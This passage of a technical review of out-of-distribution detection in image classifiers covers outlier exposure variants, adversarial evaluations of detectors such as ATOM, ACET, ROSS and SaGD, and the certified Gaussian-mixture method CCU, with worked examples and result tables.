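| Familiar data | Near OOD AUC, plain | Near OOD AUC, exposed | Far OOD AUC, plain | Far OOD AUC, exposed | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, exposed |
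|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

Training on photographs clearly improved results on near OOD images, which training on noise had not done, but it lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, however, the exposed network did better on near OOD images than on far ones, and on ImageNet-200 exposure lowered the AUC for far images. This reversal makes sense if exposure helps most on images similar to the training outliers. One of the two near OOD test sets for each CIFAR dataset is Tiny ImageNet, which consists of other ImageNet classes, so its images come from the same source as the outliers. The far test images include digits and textures, which look quite different from the outliers.

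The near OOD results may therefore overstate how well the method works, even though no class occurs in both the training outliers and the test images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the detector learns how two datasets differ in style instead of how they differ in content. A time-series benchmark, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), is stricter and requires the training outliers to come from the far group when the test inputs are near OOD, and vice versa.

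### Outlier exposure in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed the target that outliers get, the part of the network that training acts on, and the source of the outliers.

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and a network trained to treat both classes as equally likely has to discard this information, which they call over-softening. Their method, AOE, divides the network's logits for an outlier by a temperature and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. With the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the first example and a temperature of 4, the target would be 48% cat, 29% dog and 23% horse, instead of 33% each. Training adjusts the temperature along with the network.

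On CIFAR-100, AOE cut the false positive rate for far OOD images from 54.8% to 46.1%. The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks, about two percentage points on ImageNet-200. Wan and colleagues also argue mathematically that uniform targets limit the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This argument is weaker than the experiments because it compares upper limits on the gap, and a smaller upper limit does not prove that the gap itself is smaller. Their tests suggest that learning the temperature mainly makes the results more stable. A fixed temperature of 4.5 gave a similar average rate of 46.3% on the same CIFAR-100 test, but with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points between runs instead of 2.3.

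Larger gains have come from using the network's internal values. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents RecOE, a method that works with features, the values in the last hidden layer. RecOE learns two small sets of directions in the space of features. One captures most of the variation among familiar images, and the other does the same for outliers. For a new image, RecOE measures how much of the feature vector each set fails to reproduce. If the outlier directions reproduce the vector better than the familiar ones do, the image is probably OOD.

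On CIFAR-10, RecOE reduced the average false positive rate to 4.4%, from 13.8% with ordinary outlier exposure. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar data, it reduced the rate from 61.9% to 36.3%, and the improvement over earlier methods was greatest on near OOD images. Training took 18% longer per pass through the CIFAR-10 data. The choice of outliers still mattered. When Shen and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a lower false positive rate than ordinary outlier exposure but also a lower AUC (80.8% against 85.8%).

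RecOE also does not serve CEDA's original aim, because its loss has no term that lowers the class probabilities on outliers. The classifier may therefore remain highly confident about an image that the separate score flags. This is not a drawback for a system that uses only the score, but anyone who relies on the probabilities gets no warning.

Changing the loss alone may not help much. In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared outlier exposure with three alternatives: an extra class for outliers, a separate output that tells familiar inputs from outliers, and a method that raises an "energy" computed from the logits on outliers. All four performed similarly when trained in exactly the same way. RecOE's results suggest that changing the features and the score can achieve more.

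Other researchers have tried to do without real outliers, which are not always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faulty machines by their sound. Recordings of working machines are easy to collect, but faults are too rare to provide a varied set of outliers. One solution is to make outliers from the familiar data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) builds on VOS, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws artificial outliers from its edges. These outliers are feature vectors, not images, so they train only the last part of the network to recognise outliers.

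A diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, can generate outlier images. *BOOD* (2025) creates artificial outlier features and turns them into images with such a model. *GOOD* (2025) steers the model's steps directly towards unfamiliar images. It is unrelated to the certified Tübingen method of the same name. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies artificial outliers to finding unknown objects on roads.

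Coverage is also a problem for artificial outliers. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a key challenge to generate outliers that are varied and representative but still distinct from the familiar data. *BootOOD* (2025), which derives its outliers entirely from the features of familiar images, gives two reasons for avoiding real ones: even a carefully chosen collection may miss the fine distinctions that near OOD detection requires, and making one classifier handle many kinds of outliers can reduce its accuracy. This loss in accuracy can be much larger on familiar classes in an altered style than on standard test images; Li and colleagues measured a drop of more than 10%.

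## Do adversarially trained detectors survive stronger attacks?

The robustness of a network trained with ACET depends on the altered images that the search during training missed. Later evaluations found many such images, and some published detectors had almost no robustness. Results also varied widely between networks trained in similar ways, which makes the failures harder to explain.

### Why a search can stop before it starts

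PGD can stall around unfamiliar images because training for low confidence often leaves the network without a gradient there. When a ReLU unit is off, a small change to its weighted sum doesn't change its output. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that every unit in some layer may be off around an unfamiliar image. All later layers then receive constant values, and the gradient is exactly zero. Attacks on familiar images rarely have this problem, because an accurate classifier's output has to depend on what those images show and is unlikely to be constant across a whole ball.

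A two-class classifier for images with a single pixel x could have a logit of max(0, 100(x − 0.42)) for class A and 0 for class B. For an unfamiliar image with x = 0.35, both logits are 0, so the confidence is 50%, and the gradient is zero. PGD started there doesn't move, so the classifier looks robust. But an attacker who may change x by up to 0.1 can reach 0.45, where class A's logit is 3 and the confidence is 95.3%.

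A random starting point in this ball has a 15% chance of landing above 0.42, where the gradient leads upward. With five random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. Real images have thousands of pixels, and the part of the ball with a usable gradient may be much smaller.

### Getting the search moving

A good evaluation therefore requires choosing starting points carefully. On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ordinary random starts often put the image straight into a flat region, so they started within 0.01 of the original instead. In a separate attack, they first raised the contrast as far as the radius allowed by setting pixels above 0.7 to 1 and darkening all others by 0.3. Meinke and colleagues, who worked with colour photographs, lowered the contrast by moving every pixel towards mid-grey. They also started from three random points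 in the ball and three copies of the image with very faint noise.

A search that starts well can still get stuck in a flat region. Both groups used a version of PGD that increases the step size by 10% after each step that raises the confidence and halves it after each step that doesn't.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also transferred attacks between networks. For each network, they took the most successful altered images from attacks on all the other networks and continued the search from there. Without transfer, CEDA looked much more robust than it was, but outlier exposure did not, although the two methods have nearly equivalent losses. An evaluation without transfer would therefore have exaggerated the difference between them.

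Attacks can also work without gradients. Meinke and colleagues ran Square Attack with 5,000 queries to the network. It tries random changes to the input and keeps those that raise the score. Square Attack also can't tell which direction to move in where the score is flat, but a random change can carry the input past the flat region.

Meinke and colleagues could check the strength of their attacks on their own certified detector, because no attack can push its AUC below the guaranteed value. On the test sets in their main comparison, the attacks came within 1.4 percentage points of that limit. But on uniform noise, a CIFAR-10 detector had an adversarial AUC of 94.7% and a guaranteed AUC of only 35.0%, and they suspect that a stronger attack might lower the adversarial AUC. Attacks that work well against one detector also may not work well against others. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that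 some of their adversarial AUCs may still be too high, despite the effort they put into the attacks.

### ATOM and the retest

*ATOM* (2020) adds outlier mining, which selects the most informative training outliers from a large pool, to adversarial training. Most outliers in a random sample are easy to separate from the familiar data. A page of text, for example, looks so different from an animal that a detector can place the boundary almost anywhere between them. ATOM concentrates on outliers close to the current boundary, which draws the boundary more tightly around the familiar data. Training on attacked versions of these outliers is meant to add a margin, so that a small change cannot move an unfamiliar image across the boundary.

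ATOM's developers reported near-perfect adversarial AUCs for a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Meinke and colleagues used a much smaller radius, 0.01, to test the ATOM and ACET networks that the developers had trained. They also retrained both methods with the developers' code, but with a different architecture and different training outliers. The table shows the results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. It also includes Bitterwolf and colleagues' earlier result for their own ACET network, at the same radius of 0.01.

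| Network | Architecture | Training outliers | Training radius | Ordinary AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, Bitterwolf and colleagues | Plain convolutional | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.01 | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| ACET, ATOM's developers | DenseNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.031 | 91.2% | 80.5% |
| ACET, retrained | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 0.01 | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| ATOM, ATOM's developers | DenseNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.031 | 93.7% | 14.4% |
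| ATOM, retrained | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 0.01 | 78.3% | 21.7% |

ACET's scores of 74.5% and 4.0% come from different networks, so the drop doesn't show the effect of better attacks. The same attacks that produced the 4.0% left another ACET network at 80.5%. The attacks also differed in kind as well as strength, since the earlier evaluation used transfer, while the retest added Square Attack and more varied starting points. Meinke and colleagues write that their retraining is not to blame, because the developers' networks do even worse. On this pair of datasets, the developers' network does worse for ATOM but not for ACET.

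The training outliers may explain part of the gap. Both high-scoring ACET networks had trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR datasets. With OpenImages, a collection of ordinary photographs, all methods separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 less well, even without an attack. But suitable outliers are not enough, because when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, the developers' ACET and ATOM networks had also trained on Tiny Images and both had an adversarial AUC of 0.2%.

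Unreliable training is another likely cause. The retrained ACET network had an adversarial AUC of 5.6% on OpenImages test pictures, which come from the same source as its training outliers, so a failure to generalise to new kinds of images can't fully explain the result. It scored 91.3% on one resized set of LSUN scenes but 3.7% on classrooms from the same collection. Meinke and colleagues observed that training with either ACET or ATOM sometimes produces almost no robustness. Their retrained ATOM network did better with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, reaching 50.3%, but it lost a lot of accuracy, and its adversarial AUC fell to 10.4% when they raised the attack radius to 0.031.

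The retest found altered images that get high confidence, which disproves the claim of near-perfect robustness for both of the ATOM networks that the developers supplied and for one of their two ACET networks. It doesn't follow that every ACET network fails, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the effects of architecture, outliers, attack and chance. Separating them would require running the newer attacks on the older network, or training one architecture several times on each set of outliers.

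### Attacking the detector instead of the classifier

An attack can also fail because it has the wrong objective. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier evaluations that tried to change the predicted class instead of the detection score. They tested both kinds of attack on OSAD, a defence that trains on attacked familiar images and learns to remove the perturbations. OSAD's detection AUC was 81.3% when the attack altered familiar images to change their predicted class, but 54.4% when it targeted the detection score.

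Azizmalayeri and colleagues then attacked a range of detectors at a radius of 8/255 and averaged the results over eight unfamiliar datasets. They report that almost all earlier defences did worse than chance. Their test was harder than the Tübingen group's because the attacker could lower the scores of familiar images as well as raise those of unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ATOM's AUC fell from 98.3% to 6.7% when both kinds of image could be altered, and to 44.7% when only unfamiliar images could be. ALOE, which trains on attacked images of both kinds, fell from 84.3% to 28.7% in the harder test and to 53.8%, slightly above chance, in the easier one.

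Their own detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), did better. It takes features from a network that others had already trained to resist attacks, and a second network learns to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar features come partly from attacked photographs of food and partly from a generator that learns to imitate familiar features. ATD's AUC was 94.3% without an attack, 86.2% with attacks on unfamiliar images and 69.3% with attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar images. When features from an ordinary network replaced the robust ones, the last figure dropped to 2.9%.

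ATD faced 100 PGD steps, ten times as many as most of its competitors, but from only one random starting point. Given the trouble with flat regions, this is weak evidence of robustness. For ATOM, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and attacks on unfamiliar images only, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUC of 72.8% at radius 0.031. At a third of that radius, Meinke and colleagues measured at most 15.0% for the developers' ATOM network on any of their four main test sets. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so a complete search of it could not give a higher AUC on the same network and images. The test images differed, and the networks may have too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search from one starting point missed many stronger attacks.

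### Two recent defences

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, present ROSS, which can be added to an existing classifier without retraining. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an ordinary detection score for each. It then takes the median score m and the median absolute deviation d, which is the typical distance of the scores from m. Unfamiliar images tend to have less stable scores, so ROSS rewards stability, but only above a threshold t that 95% of familiar images exceed:

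ROSS score = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + 0.05/d)

For example, suppose t is 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If d is 0.02 for one and 0.10 for the other, their ROSS scores are 1.3 and 0.9. An image with a median of 0.5, which is below t, scores 0.5 however stable it is. Without the threshold, unfamiliar images whose scores are stable but low would also get the bonus.

Stoica and colleagues attacked the underlying score with 40 steps of PGD and averaged the results over six unfamiliar datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and attacks that raise the scores of unfamiliar images, the AUCs were as follows:

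| Attack radius | Confidence alone | ROSS with confidence | ROSS with its best underlying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 57.8% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| 4/255 | 25.1% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| 8/255 | 3.8% | 52.7% | 58.8% |

The best underlying score, fDBD, estimates how far an image lies from the boundaries between classes. Even with fDBD, detection at the largest radius is only moderately better than chance, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data it is worse than chance, at 44.7%. Weaker noise improves detection without an attack but worsens it under attack. In tests with GEN, a score based on how evenly the class probabilities are spread, weak noise gave an AUC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% at radius 8/255, compared with 84.7% and 54.3% for the standard setting.

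The main results come from attacks on the underlying score, not on the ROSS score itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS directly by averaging gradients over random noise, but this attack was weaker, with an AUC about three points higher than under the standard attack. They attribute this to noisy gradient estimates. But an attacker who knows about ROSS could start from the result of the standard attack and keep any improvement, so a well-designed attack on ROSS should do at least as well. The robustness of ROSS has only been shown empirically, whereas other methods use random noise to prove a bound.

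*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports results that look much stronger. Its method, SaGD, trains on attacked familiar images and needs no outliers. It maps images into two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and favours network weights that can change slightly without sharply increasing the loss. An image counts as unfamiliar if its features are far from those of the nearest training images. Li, Chang and Chen tested SaGD with five kinds of attack on familiar and unfamiliar images, each with ten steps and a radius of 8/255. Averaged over these attacks and the test without an attack, SaGD's AUC was 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.4% and 77.4% for ATD. On CIFAR-10 it still reached 93.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

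These figures probably reflect the attacks more than the defence. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, SaGD's AUC was 87.3% without an attack and 88.1% under PGD. An effective attack on the detection score would not improve detection, since it could leave the images unchanged. ATD's results under one of the attacks were identical to its results without any attack. ATOM kept an AUC of 72.6% under PGD on CIFAR-10, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reduced it to 6.7% at the same radius on a partly overlapping collection of datasets. Most likely, the attacks targeted the predicted class, the same weakness that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found in the evaluation of OSAD. SaGD may still be robust, but these tests give little evidence of it.

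### Bounds instead of searches

More careful attacks would improve these evaluations, but they cannot prove that a detector is robust. A detector that survives every known attack may fail against the next one, as ATOM did, and nobody can tell in advance how much worse it would do against a better search. Certificates avoid this problem because they rely on a calculation instead of a search.

Such a calculation still works in flat regions. In the one-pixel example, x can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.45, so the unit's weighted sum lies between −17 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 3, and the confidence is at most 95.3%. A PGD search from the original image would have given 50%.

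## How can a density model force confidence down with distance?

The first method with a proof of low confidence far from the training data is Meinke and Hein's certified certain uncertainty (CCU). It adds a second model to the classifier to estimate how common inputs like the current one are. The ReLU network itself remains overconfident, but CCU averages its probabilities with uniform ones, which get almost all the weight far from the training data.

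### Averaging two answers

CCU builds in the formula for the ideal output of a network trained with outlier exposure:

pₖ(x) = q(x) · pₖ(x if familiar) + (1 − q(x)) · 1/K

As before, q(x) is the probability that x is familiar. The network supplies the class probabilities for familiar inputs, and unfamiliar ones get 1/K for every class. Outlier exposure leaves the network to learn q implicitly, whereas CCU calculates it from two densities. A density is a probability per unit of volume: p_in(x) is high where familiar inputs are common, and p_out(x) is high where unfamiliar ones are. If both kinds of input are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

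q(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

Meinke and Hein used equal odds in their experiments, although they note that the choice should in principle reflect the cost of overconfident predictions.

Averaging never changes the label, because it shrinks every class probability by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each. It does limit the confidence. Write r for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), so that q = r/(1 + r). The network's probability for a class cannot exceed 1, and therefore

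confidence ≤ q + (1 − q)/K = (1 + Kr) / [K(1 + r)]

With ten classes, the right-hand side is at most 11% only if 1 + 10r ≤ 1.1(1 + r), which means r ≤ 0.1/8.9, or about 0.011, so the out-distribution density must be at least 89 times the in-distribution density. This calculation doesn't involve the network, so the guarantee depends only on the two densities.

### Why not a deep generative model?

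Deep generative models fit images far better than any simple density, but they can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density some 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher for the house numbers.

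PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, two other types of generative model, showed the same pattern. So did Glow when trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on handwritten digits. But the effect did not occur in reverse when a Glow model was trained on house numbers, as it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

One explanation is that a high density doesn't make an input typical. In a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations from it. An input near the centre therefore has a higher density than any real sample but looks like none of them. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical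 of the training data, not just high, and detected several of the difficult datasets this way. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios and corrections for an image's complexity among the other remedies.

Meinke and Hein's second objection, which matters more for a proof, was that they knew of no direct way to control the likelihood that a deep generative model assigns far from its training data. They therefore chose Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of Gaussians. These model images much more crudely, but an explicit formula gives their density at every point. Gaussian mixtures also have the typicality problem, since a bland image near the centre of a Gaussian gets a very high density. But CCU's proof only needs to control the density moving outward from the data, and a Gaussian's density always falls with distance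 from its centre.

### Measuring distance between images

CCU uses 100 Gaussians for the in-distribution and 100 for the out-distribution. Each has a centre and a width, and its density at x depends only on the distance from x to the centre. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how different two images are, so Meinke and Hein divide the difference in each direction by the amount the training images vary in that direction. In symbols,

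d(x, y) = ‖C^(−1/2)(x − y)‖

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images, calculated from randomly shifted and, for some datasets, mirrored copies. Suppose two images differ by 0.5 in some direction. If the training images have a standard deviation of 5 in that direction, the difference contributes a distance of 0.1. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, it contributes 10.

Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness but very little in the fine differences between neighbouring pixels. Uniform noise consists mostly of such differences, so this metric places it very far from any photograph. In some directions the training images hardly vary at all, and dividing by nearly zero would make distances extremely large. Meinke and Hein therefore raise any variance (the square of the standard deviation) below one millionth of the largest to that value, which limits the ratio between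 the largest and smallest standard deviations to 1,000.

### Why the out-distribution needs wider Gaussians

A one-dimensional example with two classes shows how the average behaves. Let each mixture consist of a single Gaussian with its centre at 0, and let the standard deviation be 1 for the in-distribution and 2 for the out-distribution. Suppose the network is 100% confident everywhere. The ratio of the densities is then

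r = 2 · exp(−x²/2 + x²/8) = 2 · exp(−3x²/8)

The factor 2 appears because a Gaussian twice as wide is half as high.

| x | Density ratio r | Weight of the network q | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 1.37 | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 30.9% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 0.068 | 6.4% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 0.02% | 50.0% |

Both densities approach zero as x grows, but the narrower one does so much faster, and only their ratio matters. If the two widths are swapped, the ratio grows with distance instead, and the combined confidence at x = 5 is 99.99%. Equal widths don't work either. If both standard deviations are 1 and the in-distribution Gaussian is centred at 1, the ratio is exp(x − 0.5), so confidence falls as x decreases but approaches 100% as x increases.

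With many Gaussians, the theorem requires every out-distribution Gaussian to be wider than every in-distribution one. A single out-distribution Gaussian wider than all the in-distribution ones would be enough for the limit alone, because it would dominate far enough from the data. The stricter condition ensures that the formula for the distance holds for whichever pair of Gaussians is relevant at a given input.

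### Training both parts together

CCU fits the network and the Gaussians by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. The quantity to maximise has four parts:

1. The log probability that the combined model gives to the correct class of each training image.
2. The average log probability over all classes for each training outlier, which is highest when the output is uniform.
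3. The log of the average of p_in and p_out at each training image.
4. The same quantity at each training outlier.

The CCU loss becomes ordinary outlier exposure if the network alone replaces the combined model and the last two parts of the loss are dropped. In CCU, the classification terms also influence the Gaussians, and the Gaussians determine how much a confident mistake by the network adds to the loss.

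Meinke and Hein took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. They considered a uniform density for the out-distribution, which assumes nothing about the unfamiliar images, but preferred to fit a density to photographs. Before joint training, they fitted the in-distribution Gaussians to the training images and the out-distribution Gaussians to 20,000 outliers. The density and classification terms differ greatly in size, so Meinke and Hein had to train the Gaussians with a very small learning rate, 0.00001. They also had to exempt the Gaussians from weight decay.

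The out-distribution Gaussians start wider, but the likelihood doesn't keep them that way. After every update, the training procedure therefore widens any whose standard deviation is less than twice the largest in-distribution standard deviation.

### How far is far enough?

The asymptotic guarantee keeps every class probability at or below (1 + δ)/K for a chosen tolerance δ, and by the bound on confidence it is enough that r ≤ δ/(K − 1). The proof finds the distance beyond which this must hold:

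1. **Limit the in-distribution density from above.** Among the in-distribution Gaussians, take the one whose centre is the fewest standard deviations from x. Let σ be its standard deviation and D the distance from x to its centre. No other Gaussian's exponential is larger, so p_in(x) ≤ A · exp(−D²/2σ²), where A is the sum of the peak heights of all the in-distribution Gaussians.

2. **Limit the out-distribution density from below.** A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so a single out-distribution Gaussian is enough. Let B be its peak height, θ its standard deviation and M the distance between its centre and the centre from step 1. By the triangle inequality, x is at most D + M from its centre, so p_out(x) ≥ B · exp(−(D + M)²/2θ²).

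3. **Compare the exponents.** Dividing the two limits gives

   r ≤ (A/B) · exp(−D²/2σ² + (D + M)²/2θ²)

   Since θ is larger than σ, the negative term eventually outweighs the positive one, and r tends to zero.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/(K − 1) gives a quadratic equation in D. With Δ = θ²/σ² − 1 and s for the distance between the training example nearest to x and the in-distribution centre, a sufficient distance from that training example is

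s + M · (2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + (θ/√Δ) · √(2 · ln[(K − 1)A / (δB)])

The first term is needed because the theorem uses distance from training examples, whereas the Gaussians use distance from their centres. The second covers the case where the out-distribution Gaussian's centre is on the far side of the data from x, which lowers its density at x. The third is the distance needed even if the centres coincide. It depends on the tolerance only through the square root of a logarithm, so a stricter limit on confidence requires little extra distance.

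Δ measures how much wider the out-distribution Gaussian is. Training keeps θ at least twice as large as σ, so Δ is at least 3 and the factor multiplying M is at most 1.24. If θ were only 10% larger than σ, the factor would be 11.7, and it grows without limit as the two widths approach each other. The relevant pair of Gaussians depends on x, but there are only 10,000 pairs, so the largest of their distances is sufficient for every pair.

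Meinke and Hein's published formula omits the 2 under the last square root, although the algebra in their proof requires it. In the one-dimensional example, with a training point at 0 and δ = 0.1, the limit on confidence is 55%. The published formula gives a distance of 2.0, where the confidence is still 65%. Restoring the 2 gives a distance of 2.83, where the confidence is 54.5%. The error affects only the stated distance; the confidence still tends to 1/K.

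The transition is much more abrupt in the space of images. For CIFAR-10-sized images and two Gaussians with the same centre and θ = 2σ, the ratio of peak heights is 2³⁰⁷². The two densities are equal about 75.4σ from the centre, and less than 0.1σ farther out, the out-distribution density is 90 times higher. A typical sample from the in-distribution Gaussian lies 55σ from the centre. The weight q is therefore close to 1 or 0 for nearly every image, and an unfamiliar photograph well inside the boundary keeps whatever confidence the network gives it.

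The theorem holds for any classifier, however overconfident, because the proof replaces the network's output with its worst possible value. The network inside CCU still approaches full certainty in almost every direction, as the ReLU theorem shows. The guarantee therefore does not cover a system that uses the network's logits directly, without the averaging step.

### From a distance to a ball

The same argument gives a local certificate. Take a ball of radius R around an input x₀, measured with CCU's own metric. No point in the ball can be closer to an in-distribution centre μ than d(x₀, μ) − R, or zero if the ball contains the centre. No point can be farther from an out-distribution centre ν than d(x₀, ν) + R. Putting the smallest possible distances into p_in and the largest into p_out gives an upper limit b on the density ratio everywhere in the ball, and hence

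confidence in the ball ≤ (1 + Kb) / [K(1 + b)]

For the ball from 4 to 6 in the one-dimensional example, the formula combines the in-distribution density at 4 with the out-distribution density at 6, which gives b = 0.060 and an upper bound of 52.8% on confidence. The true maximum confidence, at x = 4, is 50.2%. The bound is loose because no single point can be at both ends of the ball. Meinke and Hein note that it is tight only for unusual arrangements of the centres.

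Because b grows with R, there is a largest ball for any desired limit on confidence. Meinke and Hein found its radius by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible radii.

### Tests on certified noise

Meinke and Hein drew 200 uniform noise images for each of five datasets. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1 times the minimum (11% with ten classes and 1.1% on CIFAR-100). They then attacked CCU and nine other methods inside these balls, using PGD with 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. An attack succeeded if it found an image that received higher confidence than the median familiar test image.

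| Familiar data | Test error, plain | Test error, outlier exposure | Test error, CCU | Attack success, outlier exposure | Attack success, ACET | Attack success, CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
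| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% |

The plain networks also failed every time, as did ensembles of five networks. Outlier exposure failed even though it gives low confidence to unaltered noise. On CIFAR-10, its AUC for uniform noise was 98.8% before the attack and 0% after it. CCU was almost as accurate as the plain network on four of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 its error was 2.6 percentage points higher. Meinke and Hein nevertheless conclude that CCU does not reduce accuracy.

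CCU was certain to succeed in this test because Meinke and Hein chose the balls so that their proof applied. The shape of the balls also favoured CCU. They are ellipsoids stretched along the directions in which the training images vary most, and some of the altered images ended up far from the original noise. Meinke and Hein checked that none of the balls contained a training or test image.

A second version of ACET shows how much the shape of the region around each image matters. Meinke and Hein trained it on uniform noise with an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Attacks on uniform noise still succeeded on 64.5% of the images for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for CIFAR-100, even though this training should have prepared the model well for them. Meinke and Hein attribute this to the very small overlap between the balls used in training and the ellipsoids used in the test.

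The certificate also guarantees a minimum AUC, calculated by assuming that every altered noise image reaches the certified confidence limit. On CIFAR-10, CCU gave 5.3% of the familiar test images less than 11% confidence, so the guaranteed AUC was 94.7%. It was 98.7% on CIFAR-100, 99.9% on SVHN and 100% on the other two datasets. The attacks did not lower the AUC below 100% on any of the five.

### Closer to the data

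On unaltered images, CCU improves on outlier exposure mainly in detecting noise. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUC in Meinke and Hein's tests was 94.6% on smoothed noise, compared with 86.9% for outlier exposure. On other photographs the two methods performed similarly, with CCU often slightly behind. For example, its AUC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for outlier exposure.

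Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained CCU with a different architecture and tested it on l-infinity balls. Their results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01 were as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary AUC, outlier exposure | Ordinary AUC, CCU | Adversarial AUC, outlier exposure | Adversarial AUC, CCU | Guaranteed AUC, CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.4% | 93.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
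| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 3.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 98.9% | 99.3% | 20.0% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 98.7% | 100.0% | 75.7% | 100.0% | 0% |

CCU withstood the attacks somewhat better than outlier exposure here, but its adversarial AUC of 23.3% is still far worse than guessing. On handwritten letters, with MNIST as the familiar data and a radius of 0.3, CCU's adversarial AUC was only 3.1%, compared with 50.9% for outlier exposure.

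The guaranteed AUC is zero even for uniform noise, where the attacks found no weakness. An l-infinity ball is a cube, and to cover it, CCU's certificate needs an ellipsoid that contains the whole cube. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of a cube with radius 0.01 are 0.55 from its centre in Euclidean distance, 55 times as far as the centres of its faces. CCU's metric also magnifies differences in the directions where training images hardly vary, by up to 1,000 times as much as in the most variable direction. The ellipsoid is therefore so large that the certified limit on confidence exceeded the highest confidence on any familiar test image.

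Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the failure on noise to this mismatch between the two kinds of ball. A more basic problem with photographs is that the Gaussian mixtures cannot distinguish a chimpanzee from a dog. Meinke and colleagues consider such mixtures too weak for complex image classification. They left CCU out of their main comparison because in earlier tests it had improved on outlier exposure only for images very far from the training data. Their detector, ProoD, keeps CCU's averaging formula but replaces the two densities with a network that estimates q directly, so it needs a different asymptotic proof.

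Meinke's dissertation, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), gives a similar assessment. It says that the method is easy to train, allows a free choice of architecture and gives provably low confidence very far from the training data, but that the local certificates cover only very specific perturbations of data that is already easy to distinguish.

### Densities on features instead of pixels

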